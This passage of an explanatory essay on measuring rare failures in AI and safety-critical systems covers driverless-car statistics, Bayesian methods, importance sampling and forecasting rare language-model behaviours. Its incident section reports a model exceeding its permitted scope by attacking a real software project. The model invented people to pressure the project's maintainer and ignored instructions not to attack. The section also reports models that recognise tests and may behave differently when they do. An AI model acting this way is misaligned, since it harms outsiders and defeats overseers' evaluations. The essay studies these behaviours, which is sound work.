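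The 33% is only a rough guide, because the design effect describes the uncertainty of an average, and a record with no errors has no variation to measure. For the same reason, the evaluators can't estimate ρ from such a record. They have to estimate it from an earlier version of the system that made errors, or assume a cautious value.

*AgentS4D* (2026), a safety benchmark for AI agents, deals with similar test cases by resampling. It draws 76 source tasks at random, allowing repeats, and keeps all the test cases derived from each task together. Doing this 5,000 times shows how much the result depends on which tasks are in the benchmark. This method can't help with a clean record either, because every resample is also clean and the interval runs from zero to zero.

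Errors also cluster in real use. A poor camera image, for example, can cause a driverless car to miss an object and then misjudge where things are on the road (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *A Computationally Efficient Learning of Artificial Intelligence System Reliability Considering Error Propagation*). Counting these as three independent errors would be wrong.

The same problem can make a system seem to be improving. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) analysed 479 occasions between December 2017 and November 2019 when test cars from four companies left self-driving mode. Waymo's rate of these events per mile appeared to be falling, but its monthly counts varied about twice as much as they would if the events were independent. After allowing for this extra variation, the researchers could no longer distinguish the trend from no change.

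### Targets too strict to test

Some targets are so strict that no feasible number of trials could show that a system meets them. Ricky Butler and George Finelli made this argument in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). A typical target for a critical system on an airliner is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. By the rule of three, showing that a system meets this target would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340 years with 1,000 copies running day and night.

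Butler and Finelli also rejected two shortcuts. One is to extrapolate from the falling failure rate as programmers fix faults, which still requires too much testing. The other is to run several separately written programs side by side and multiply their failure probabilities. Two programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours will rarely fail together if their failures are independent. But different programmers can make the same mistake, and showing that joint failures are rare enough would take as much testing as verifying the original target.

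Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). If an evaluator starts by treating all failure rates as equally plausible, and the system then runs for t hours without failing, Bayes' rule gives a probability of t / (t + s) that it will run for another s hours without failing. A system that has run for ten years without failing therefore has only a 50% chance of running for another ten without failing.

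Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock applied the classical calculation to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they are at least as safe (recounted in Zhao, Salako and colleagues, *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, 2020). A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. If the true death rate of driverless cars were only 20% lower than that of human drivers, showing that they are safer would take about 5 billion miles.

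These arguments are about testing alone. They don't show that the systems are unsafe or that other evidence is worthless. They also depend on the target. A company with enough customers can accumulate 275 million miles of driving in much less than 12.5 years.

### What 271 million driverless miles show

Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta by the end of June 2026. It compares their crash rates with those of average human drivers of passenger vehicles on the same kinds of road in the same areas, excluding motorways, and gives more weight to the places where its cars drive most. Waymo's crash rates include any crash involving one of its cars, whoever was at fault.

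| Crash outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction | 95% interval for the reduction |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo car | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% | 92% to 98% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

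The published reductions imply about 183, 80, 13 and 3 Waymo crashes in the four rows. The intervals follow from those counts if crashes are independent and the human rates are exact. Even with three crashes, the result in the last row is clear, because human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance. If Waymo had wrongly left out ten serious crashes, the reduction would still be about 78%.

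The human rates are less certain than they appear in the table. Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that go unreported to the police. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo makes no such correction for airbags or serious injuries, so those comparisons probably favour the human drivers. It also can't adjust for time of day, because the human mileage data don't include it.

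*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an independent study, reached a similar result with different methods. The researchers work at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers. They read the reports of crashes during about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's rate of such crashes was 0.32 times the human rate, with a 95% interval from 0.25 to 0.40. For crashes with non-fatal injuries, the ratio was 0.19 (0.11 to 0.32). About half the Waymo cars in these crashes were empty, which reduces injuries but doesn't explain why there were fewer crashes.

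In the same study, the ratio for crashes with cyclists was 1.19, but the interval ran from 0.38 to 3.69 because there were only three such crashes. The cars could have been much safer or much more dangerous around cyclists than human drivers. Waymo's larger data set has nine injury crashes with cyclists, where human drivers would have had 65.

Deaths remain the hardest outcome to assess. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal Waymo crashes in 50 million miles, but human drivers in the same areas would have had only 1.1 on average over that distance. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had a 33% chance of having no fatal crashes.

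Waymo says it still hasn't driven enough miles to detect a significant difference in fatal crashes, and it doesn't report them separately. Its total is just short of RAND's 275 million miles, but that requirement applies only if there have been no deaths, and a single fatal crash would raise it to about 435 million. The requirement also depends on the comparison group. Teoh and colleagues' figures for city drivers imply 2.2 fatal crash involvements per 100 million miles, twice the rate RAND used. Using that higher rate would reduce the requirement to 136 million miles without a fatal crash. The two rates differ partly because RAND counted deaths, while the city rate counts vehicles in fatal crashes.

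The evidence therefore supports the claim that Waymo's cars have had fewer injury crashes and fewer serious crashes than average human drivers in these areas, but it does not yet establish a lower rate of fatal crashes. Demonstrating a death rate 100 times lower than RAND's human rate would require 27.5 billion miles without a death. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) puts Waymo's total at 170.7 million miles at the end of 2025, so the fleet added roughly 100 million miles in six months. At that pace, driving 27.5 billion miles would take more than a century.

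All the cars run similar software, so their errors may not be independent. A fault that appears only during a rare event, such as a flood, could affect hundreds of cars on the same day, and 271 million ordinary miles would provide little evidence of whether such a fault exists.

### Adding evidence from outside the trials

The rule of three uses only the trial results. Engineers may also have good reason to trust a design, such as having verified a simple backup system that stops the car when the main software fails. Bayesian inference can combine such evidence with the trials, but it normally starts from a prior distribution, which gives a probability to every possible failure rate. Nobody can justify such a detailed claim about rates near one in a billion. When the trials produce few or no failures, the conclusion may depend mostly on details of the prior that someone chose for mathematical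 convenience.

Strigini, Zhao and others have developed conservative Bayesian inference to avoid this problem. The evaluator makes only a limited claim, and the method finds the prior distribution consistent with it that gives the least favourable answer. In their driverless car example, Zhao and colleagues use two claims:

- There is a probability θ that the death rate is no higher than ε, the goal the engineers were aiming for.
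- The rate can't be below one death in 10¹⁵ miles, because a tyre or an engine can fail even if the software is perfect.

The result is a lower bound on the probability that the rate meets a required limit p, which is less strict than ε. After n clean miles, the least favourable prior puts the probability θ exactly at ε and the remaining 1 − θ just above p, where an unacceptable car is hardest to tell from an acceptable one. In terms of odds, Bayes' rule then gives

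odds of meeting the limit = θ / (1 − θ) × eⁿ⁽ᵖ⁻ᵋ⁾

To be 95% sure, the evaluator needs odds of 19. Let p be RAND's human death rate and ε a rate 100 times lower:

| Prior probability of reaching the goal | Clean miles needed |
|---:|---:|
| 90% | 69 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 10% | 476 million |

The driving has to multiply the odds by only 2.1 if the prior probability is 90% (odds of 9), but by 171 if it is 10% (odds of 1/9).

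The saving is justified only if the prior is. If the engineers set θ at 90% when the evidence justifies 10%, they will stop after 69 million miles and report 95% confidence, but with the justified prior the method would support only 19%. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing θ on how many similar systems, verified in the same way, later turned out to be free of safety faults. A new kind of machine learning system may have no such record. The prior also limits what testing can prove, since no number of error-free miles can support a claim stricter than ε.

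A failure has a much larger effect than under the classical method. With a 90% prior, Zhao and colleagues' formula implies that one death would raise the requirement from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion. After a death, the least favourable prior assigns 90% probability to a rate of one death in 10¹⁵ miles. A car that safe would almost never have had a death so soon, so the death is strong evidence for the unsafe alternative. The requirement then depends on the assumed lowest possible rate, which hardly matters when there have been no deaths. If that rate were one in 10¹¹ miles, the requirement after one death would be about 710 million miles.

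Evaluators can also overestimate safety while trying to be cautious. Zhao and colleagues show that the least favourable prior for one question, such as the expected death rate, is not the least favourable for another, such as the chance of meeting a limit. Using the wrong one makes the answer too optimistic. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) find that even a deliberately cautious reading of failure records can make a system look safer than it is if the records don't distinguish false positives from false negatives.

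Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, find that when trials may be correlated, more error-free trials can eventually reduce confidence in a system, unless the evaluator thinks it may have no faults at all. We would expect a very long error-free record from an excellent system, but also from one whose failures rarely start and then come in long bursts.

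### When the system or its surroundings change

An error-free record applies only to the version of the system that was tested. Pan, Hong and Xie write that a reliability claim needs results for the exact configuration in use. For an AI agent, this includes its instructions and tools as well as the model. They recommend retesting the affected parts after any change, because the earlier evidence may no longer be valid.

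Waymo's totals combine many software releases. As the company explains, separating them would leave less data for each, but the combined rate can hide a bad update. If a new release had injury crashes as often as human drivers do, its first million miles would add about four crashes to a total of 183. Waymo uses a separate review to approve each release and monitors it afterwards.

A long history of improvement doesn't solve this problem. Zhao and colleagues point out that failures can become rarer over several years even if some updates make the system worse. A forecast based on that trend would not reflect a bad update until new failures occurred. The problem is worse for systems that keep learning in use. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026) reports that robot safety standards assume fixed behaviour and provide no clear way to recertify a machine that changes after approval.

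Earlier trials count only if someone can argue that the new version is no worse than the old one. Zhao and colleagues calculate how strong that argument has to be. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million clean miles, enough to meet the human death rate with the 90% prior. If the engineers are certain the new version is no worse, it needs no further testing. If they are 99% sure, it needs about 19 million clean miles of its own, and if they are 80% sure, it needs about 170 million, more than the old version needed. The 80% case requires more because the calculation gives the old version a strong prior of its own, while the new version has only the 80% claim that it is no worse.

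For a system that judges each case separately, such as one that sorts patients by urgency, replaying old cases could provide this argument. Suppose the old version passed 30,000 trials, and the new version, run on the same inputs, gives a different answer in 200 of them. The old verdicts still apply to the other 29,800, so experts have to check only the 200. If those answers are also correct, the new version has 30,000 error-free trials. This fails if the developers used those cases to build or adjust the new version, which may then do better on them than on new patients. Replay also works less well for cars and software agents, because a different action changes what happens next, and the recording doesn't show what would have followed.

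An error-free record can become invalid when operating conditions change, even if the software stays the same. Suppose only 300 of 30,000 clean trials took place at night, and the system will now work at night half the time. Those 300 trials can't rule out a night-time error rate of 1%, so the upper bound on the overall rate rises from one in 10,000 to one in 200.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, study the opposite case, in which conditions probably get easier. In their example, a car moves from winter to summer driving, and the share of difficult situations falls from 14% to 9%. From this, they are 90% sure that the car's failure rate will be no higher in summer than in winter. Under their other assumptions, 1,000 error-free winter trials then replace only about 120 summer ones.

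Evaluators can often keep more of the old evidence if they recorded the conditions of each trial. In the night-time example, another 14,700 error-free night trials would bring the night total to 15,000 and restore the bound of one in 10,000. The daytime trials would still count if the system and daytime conditions had not changed.

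## Searching for rare failures before deployment

Testing a system on randomly chosen cases is wasteful when most cases are easy. Evaluators who know where failures are likely can run more of their trials there, then correct the result for the oversampling.

### Importance sampling

In a method statisticians call importance sampling, evaluators test risky conditions more often than they occur in use, count the failures, and weight each failure by how common its conditions really are.

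Suppose a system fails on 1% of cases in a risky group that makes up 0.1% of all cases, and never fails on the others. Its overall failure rate is 0.01 × 0.001, or 1 in 100,000. In 10,000 ordinary trials, evaluators should expect ten risky cases and 0.1 failures, so they will probably see none. If they instead draw half of the 10,000 trials from the risky group, they should expect 50 failures.

The system then fails 0.5% of the test, which is 500 times its real failure rate, because half of the trials came from a group that is rare in use. To correct for this, the evaluators give each trial a weight, which is the group's share of real cases divided by its share of the test. The weight is 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002 for a risky case and 0.999 / 0.5 = 1.998 for any other case. The estimated failure rate is

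(50 × 0.002 + 0 × 1.998) / 10,000 = 1 in 100,000

With 50 failures, the 95% interval runs from about 0.7 to 1.3 per 100,000. Ordinary testing would need five million trials to produce as many failures.

Evaluators have to get the weights from outside the test. If they assume that risky cases make up 0.1% of use and the real share is 0.3%, the true failure rate is three times the estimate, and more trials won't reveal the mistake. In air defence, for example, a test range could switch off the identification equipment on half the aircraft and measure how often crews mistake those aircraft for missiles. To turn the result into a rate for real operations, evaluators would also need to know how often the equipment fails in service. Equipment failures can go unnoticed, as on the Gettysburg, whose crew didn't know that their own ship's equipment was down.

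### When the list of risky conditions is incomplete

The 5,000 trials outside the risky group produced no failures, but by the rule of three this only shows that the failure rate there is below about 0.06%, which is 60 times the estimate of 1 in 100,000. The estimate is therefore convincing only if the evaluators have another reason to believe that failures are confined to the risky group.

Suppose the evaluators' list of risky conditions omits one that occurs in one case in 2,000, and the system fails on 20% of those cases. These failures raise the true rate from 1 to 11 per 100,000 cases. The 5,000 trials outside the risky group will contain, on average, 2.5 cases with the unlisted condition and 0.5 failures. There is a 61% chance that they contain no failures, in which case the evaluators will report one-eleventh of the true rate.

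If one such failure occurs, its weight of 1.998 raises the estimate to about 21 per 100,000, nearly twice the true rate. The estimates would average to the true rate over many repetitions of the whole test, but evaluators usually run it once. If they had put every trial in the risky group, they would have missed the unlisted condition every time.

*Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Kroll and Berzins, 2022), a report for the US Navy, argues that no practical data set can cover every event in a physical environment. It concludes that a system necessarily performs worse in real use than in tests. That is too strong, because a test made up mostly of hard cases can make a system look worse than it is, as the unweighted 0.5% does. But no list of risky conditions can be complete either, which is a good reason to keep a large share of the trials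 random.

### Searching in a simulator

When nobody knows which conditions are risky, a program can look for them in a simulator. Ritchie Lee, Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues introduced one way of doing this, adaptive stress testing, in 2015. They used it to find failures in ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of a possible collision and tells them how to avoid it. The search works as follows:

1. The simulator runs an encounter between two aircraft in short time steps.
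2. At each step, the search program chooses disturbances, such as an error in a sensor reading or a pilot who responds late. A statistical model gives the probability of each disturbance.
3. The run earns a higher score if the aircraft collide or nearly collide, and if the disturbances that led to this were likely ones.
4. A learning algorithm uses the scores to choose disturbances for the next run.

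Scoring the disturbances by probability directs the search toward the more likely failures. Suppose one collision requires the pilot to react late (1 in 100) and an independent sensor error (1 in 1,000), while another requires a gust that occurs once in 10 million encounters. The late reaction and sensor error have a combined probability of 1 in 100,000, so the first collision scores higher, and engineers would usually want to fix it first.

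However, the failure rate can be much higher than the probability of the most likely failure. A particular sequence of small disturbances might have a probability of one in a billion. If a million slightly different sequences, each just as likely, also end in a collision, the probability of a collision is about 1 in 1,000. A search that finds no failure is also hard to interpret, because it may have looked in the wrong place or settled on a suboptimal solution. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) makes this point, and also notes that searches can find failures too rare to matter.

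A related technique, multilevel splitting, does estimate the failure rate. An evaluator simulates 1,000 encounters and keeps the 100 in which the aircraft came closest to each other. The evaluator then copies these until there are 1,000 again, varies the copies at random according to how probable each disturbance is, and again keeps the closest 100. Each round keeps the most dangerous tenth of the encounters left by the round before, so if the last 100 are all collisions after five rounds, the estimated probability of a collision is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. This takes about 5,000 simulated encounters, whereas 5,000 ordinary ones would most likely contain no collision.

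Like any result from a simulator, this collision rate applies to the simulated world. If real pilots respond more slowly than the simulated ones, the estimate will be too low even if the splitting was done perfectly.

### Rare outputs of language models

Language models generate text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied how to estimate the probability that a model will produce a particular next token when that probability is too small to measure by ordinary sampling. They used three small models and eight kinds of random input, such as strings of Spanish tokens. To find the true probabilities, they ran about 4.3 billion random inputs of each kind through each model. They chose tokens with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, and allowed each estimation method only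 65,536 model runs.

Two of their methods use importance sampling. A program changes the inputs to make the target token more likely and weights each success by p(x) / q(x), where p(x) is the probability of input x under the original distribution and q(x) is its probability under the altered one. The weight of 0.002 in the earlier example is this ratio.

Another method estimates how often a model would produce the token without having to find an input that triggers it. It records the model's activations, the numbers the model computes on the way to its output, for a set of ordinary inputs. It then splits each record into two parts, combines every first part with every second part, and calculates what share of these artificial cases would produce the token. For example, 65,536 records give about 4.3 billion cases. The estimate is right only if the two parts vary independently. The method assumes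 this, but it may not be true.

Both approaches did better than ordinary sampling, and importance sampling usually did best. But Wu and Hilton warn that importance sampling will probably fail when inputs that trigger the output are hard to find. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, report that for the rarest tokens it often returns an estimate of zero, while the recombination method tends to overestimate. They developed a version of multilevel splitting that works on activations. When they penalised overestimates and underestimates equally, it was more accurate than recombination in two of the three models and about equal in the third. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, recombination could do better, because it tends to overestimate. An evaluator therefore has to decide how bad each kind of mistake is before choosing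 a method.

These experiments are far from a safety test of a chatbot. Importance sampling needs the exact probability of each input, which is easy to calculate for random strings, but nobody can calculate it for messages from real users. Harmful behaviour also rarely consists of a single token.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, do not need input probabilities because they start with a sample of queries. A model's answers vary, so a query it refuses at first may produce a harmful answer on the thousandth attempt. For each query, they measure the chance that an answer shows the behaviour in question, then use the highest of these chances to forecast how risky the worst query will be in a much larger set.

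The forecast relies on a regularity in the riskiest queries. Let p be the chance of a harmful answer to the riskiest query in a set. Each tenfold increase in the size of the set tends to multiply ln(1/p) by about the same factor. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums and minimums, gives some reason to expect this pattern. In the invented example below, the factor is two thirds:

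| Number of queries | ln(1/p) | Chance of harm from the riskiest query | |
|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | 1 in 1,000,000 | measured |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | 1 in 10,000 | measured |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | 1 in 460 | forecast |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | 1 in 60 | forecast |

A company that tests 1,000 queries might see no harmful answers and still be able to forecast that one query in 100,000 will produce them fairly often. Jones and colleagues make this kind of forecast by fitting a line through the ten riskiest queries in the sample.

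Small chances of harm also add up over many queries. If each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 50,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 86%.

To test their forecasts, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, all designed to get a model to explain how to make the substance. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the probability that the riskiest query in a set of 10,000 to 90,000 would succeed. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was about 50-fold, though mostly where the forecast and true probabilities were both tiny. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to the whole sample.

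Most of these tests measured the chance of one specific harmful sentence, because that takes little compute. A model can express the same instructions in many ways, so the true risk is higher. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled whole answers and looked for a keyword that signaled harmful content. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the riskiest query would produce that keyword more than half the time.

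All of this assumes that future queries will resemble the sample, only in greater numbers. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when future queries differ in other ways. People who want dangerous instructions change their approach when one fails. A new approach is much like the unlisted condition in the importance sampling example, because the ten riskiest queries in the old sample may give no information about it.

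### Replaying real traffic

A company that already has a model in use can test a new one on its users' queries. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took conversations with the current model from users who had agreed to such use, removed identifying information, cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages, and had the new model write the next reply. Another model graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about the use of tools. The share of replies with each kind was the forecast of how often the new model would misbehave in that way after release.

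Models can often recognise artificial tests and may behave differently as a result. Replay also reduces this problem. Signs that the model suspected a test were about as common in replayed conversations as in real use.

After releasing the new model, the researchers graded its actual conversations in the same way. They compared forecasts with outcomes for three models, and for the latest, GPT-5.4, they finalized the forecasts before looking at the outcomes. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the observed rate. When the rate of a kind of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. For the kinds that OpenAI's usual test of difficult prompts also covered, replay predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the usual test.

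Across all 60 forecasts, the correlation between predicted and observed rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. A high correlation is easy to achieve here because some kinds of misbehaviour are thousands of times more common than others, so any forecast that gets their order roughly right will correlate well with the outcomes. A more demanding test is to compare the forecasts with the assumption that rates will not change. For GPT-5.4, replay was closer to the observed rate than this assumption for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but it was no better on average. Replay was closer in 8 of the 11 cases where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, which matter most to someone deciding whether to release a model, but in only 3 of the 9 where it changed by less.

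The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model pointlessly calls a search tool as if it were a calculator. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find the cause, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 replay its own post-release conversations. The model and the users were the same, so any remaining difference from the observed rate had to come from the replay system. The replay system explained most of the largest errors, probably because tools such as web search behaved differently in the replay than in the original conversation. With a perfect replay system, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

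Outside researchers don't have access to private conversations, so *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tested the same method on WildChat, a collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024 that users agreed to make public. The forecasts were off by a factor of about three on average, and 95% were within a factor of 11, which is surprisingly good for conversations two or three years old. But the errors were about 37 times larger for six kinds of misbehaviour connected with agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks over many steps). WildChat consists mostly of short chats, so it contains few situations in which an agent could go wrong.

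Even perfect replay is ordinary sampling, so the rule of three still applies. A behaviour must occur in at least 3 of every 100,000 replies for evaluators to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once in 100,000 conversations. A catastrophic behaviour that occurs once in ten million replies would almost certainly not appear. The same model graded the replies before and after release, so the results measure how well replay predicts that model's verdicts, including its mistakes.

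### Running agents more than once

Because replay works less well for agents, evaluators can instead give an agent the same task several times and vary the conditions. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models this way, all released by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic between early 2024 and mid-2026. The study used two existing benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web and handling files. In τ-bench, the agent serves airline customers and can change bookings or issue refunds. An earlier review had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the study used only the other 26.

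Every model attempted every task five times. Rabanser and colleagues measured four aspects of reliability:

- Consistency is whether repeated runs have the same outcome, follow similar steps and cost about the same.
- Robustness is whether the agent still succeeds when tools fail, data formats change or the user phrases the request differently.
- Predictability is whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate and separates its successes from its failures.
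- Safety depends on how often the agent breaks rules, such as checking a customer's identity, and how serious the violations are.

Each task gets an outcome consistency score of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. Five successes out of five give a score of 1, four give 0.36 and three give 0.04. Five failures also give 1, since an agent that always fails is perfectly consistent, so a user also needs to know the success rate. Five runs are too few to score a single task precisely. An agent that succeeds half the time at random should score 0, but with five runs it will average 0.2.

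Overall reliability, which is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, improved much less than accuracy over the two years. It rose moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. Models that could solve a task often failed to solve it again. Most still performed well when the researchers made tools fail, but several did noticeably worse when they only reworded the instructions. An evaluator listing risky conditions would probably have included broken tools but might well have left out reworded instructions.

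Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of the average because an agent can behave well 99% of the time and cause a catastrophe the other 1%, and averaging in a good consistency score would hide the catastrophes. But their safety score is itself an average. It is 1 minus the product of the violation rate and the average severity, where severity is 0.25, 0.5 or 1. An agent therefore scores 0.99 whether it commits a violation of the highest severity in 1% of tasks or one of the lowest severity in 4%. The count of severe violations is a better measure when the concern is irreversible harm.

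The newest models broke the rules of τ-bench less often than older ones, and severe violations were rare. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. However, 26 tasks with five runs each make only 130 runs. If an agent commits no severe violation in these runs, the upper bound on its rate is 2.3% if the runs are independent, and about 11% if all five runs of a task always have the same outcome. Another language model judged whether each violation had occurred and how serious it was. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that this judge may be unreliable, and evaluators can correct for its mistakes only if people check a sample of its verdicts.

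### Replaying one incident

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, gave seven models a hacking exercise on a simulated network. To see the most the models could do, it let them use the internet and switched off their developers' filters against cyberattacks. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, a model took unauthorised action against real people or organisations in ten of the 122 runs. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and invented several people to press its maintainer to accept the code. A human maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

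Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of the ten runs were among the 43 that used Mythos 5. That is 21%. The 95% interval would be roughly 11% to 35% if the runs were independent, but they weren't, because some agents found and used accounts that an earlier agent had left behind. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the exercise seem impossible to solve by permitted means. The most serious attack happened only once, which is not enough to estimate its rate.

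In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) turned this attack into a series of trials. During a long task, software periodically condenses the agent's history into a summary, and the agent continues from there. The AISI researchers summarised the run up to just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, then restarted the model from that summary many times. Another program, with no internet access, simulated the responses of websites and tools, so no further attack could reach a real person.

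The researchers also changed the summary to see whether the model's behaviour would change. They added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every trial, even with all 16. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued the attack in 3 of 25 trials (12%, with a 95% interval of about 3% to 31%).

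They also gave the model the same summaries and asked whether an attack would harm a real person. With enough of the added information, it usually said yes, but it kept attacking when it resumed the task. Five of the other six models in this comparison showed the same discrepancy to some degree. An evaluator who only questioned the models would have badly underestimated how often they attack.

These rates apply to a model that is already about to attack. The rate of attacks in a wider setting is the chance that a run reaches such a point, multiplied by the chance that the model then goes ahead. The replays measure only the second number, which in importance sampling terms is the failure rate within the risky group. Even if it is close to 100%, attacks could occur in one run in 50 or one in 50 million, depending on how common that group is.

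Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 different simulated hacking exercises to test whether the behaviour went beyond this one case. Each started with a summary of failed attempts to solve the exercise. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, while the other six models did so in 8% or less. This shows that the July attack wasn't a one-off. But the researchers designed the exercises to resemble the incident, and nobody knows what share of real tasks they represent, so the 60% doesn't predict how often Mythos 5 would do this in ordinary use. The exercises also covered only hacking, with the usual filters off. AISI wrote after the incident that it could not yet say how likely such behaviour was in other contexts.

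Making the tests safe also made them less realistic. In 89% of its runs, GPT-6 Astra wrote in its reasoning that the tool results were fabricated, and it might act differently if it believed they were real. Anthropic's later models attacked much less often than Mythos 5, with rates of 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and zero for Opus 5.5. They also recognised much more often that the exercise was a test of their behaviour, so Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell whether these models are safer or better at spotting tests. GPT-5.5 never delivered malicious code either, but the main reasons it gave were practical obstacles, so its rate might be higher in a setting where attacking is easier.

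## When experts disagree about what the right answer was

The log of Mythos 5's attack clearly showed what the model had done, but two doctors may recommend different care after reading the same patient's notes. When they do, the number of errors evaluators count depends on which doctor they ask.

### Three causes of disagreement

Experts may disagree because they lack facts. On 29 August 2021 an American drone destroyed a car in Kabul. The military said it had stopped an Islamic State bomber. Journalists concluded that the driver worked for an aid group and had been loading containers of water. Both sides agreed that an aid worker's car was not a legitimate target, but disagreed about who was driving and what was in the car. Nineteen days after the strike, the military admitted that it had killed ten civilians, seven of them children.

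Experts can also disagree because the standard is vague. Suppose a triage scale offers "see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours" and "go to the emergency department now". Two doctors agree that a patient should be seen this evening, at a clinic or a hospital. Neither category fits, so one doctor picks the first and the other the second. Adding a category for same-day care would settle this disagreement, but more test results wouldn't.

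Sometimes the facts and the standard are both clear, and people disagree because they hold different values. Better evidence can't settle these disagreements. In 2016 Facebook removed a famous photograph of a naked girl fleeing a napalm attack in the Vietnam War. Everyone knew what the picture showed, and Facebook had a rule against images of naked children. Critics thought the picture's historical importance mattered more than the rule, and Facebook eventually restored it.

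To find out why raters disagree, evaluators can give them more information and see whether they converge. Maarten Sap and colleagues did something like this in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019). Raters were less likely to call a tweet offensive when told it was in African American English, so part of the disagreement came from missing context. If raters have the same facts and still disagree, evaluators can ask each one to write down the rule they applied. Raters who applied different rules need a clearer standard, while raters who wanted to make an exception to the same rule probably disagree about values. Some raters will have misread the case, and evaluators can correct an error rate for this if they know how often it happens.

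### The ChatGPT Health study

In January 2026 OpenAI gave a limited number of users access to ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions. Two days later, researchers at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital group, began testing how well it judged urgency. For *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026), they wrote 30 medical scenarios in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as blood tests. They submitted each of the 60 vignettes under 16 conditions, which produced 960 responses. The conditions varied the patient's race and sex, whether someone had offered an opinion such as "My friend said it's nothing serious", and whether the patient had trouble getting care.

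For each vignette, the chatbot had to choose one of four letters: A for monitoring at home, B for seeing a doctor within weeks, C for seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, and D for going to the emergency department. Three physicians had assigned one correct letter to half the vignettes and two acceptable letters to the other half.

The chatbot chose C in 33 of the 64 responses where only D was correct, an under-triage rate of 51.6%. Those 64 responses came from four vignettes about just two scenarios, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood), but headlines reported that the chatbot missed half of emergencies. After a reviewer questioned the small number of emergencies, the researchers tested the chatbot on four textbook ones: a stroke, a severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the body's main artery.

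| Emergency | Symptoms and history only | With test results |
|---|---:|---:|
| Asthma attack | 15 of 16 | 13 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 0 of 16 | 5 of 16 |
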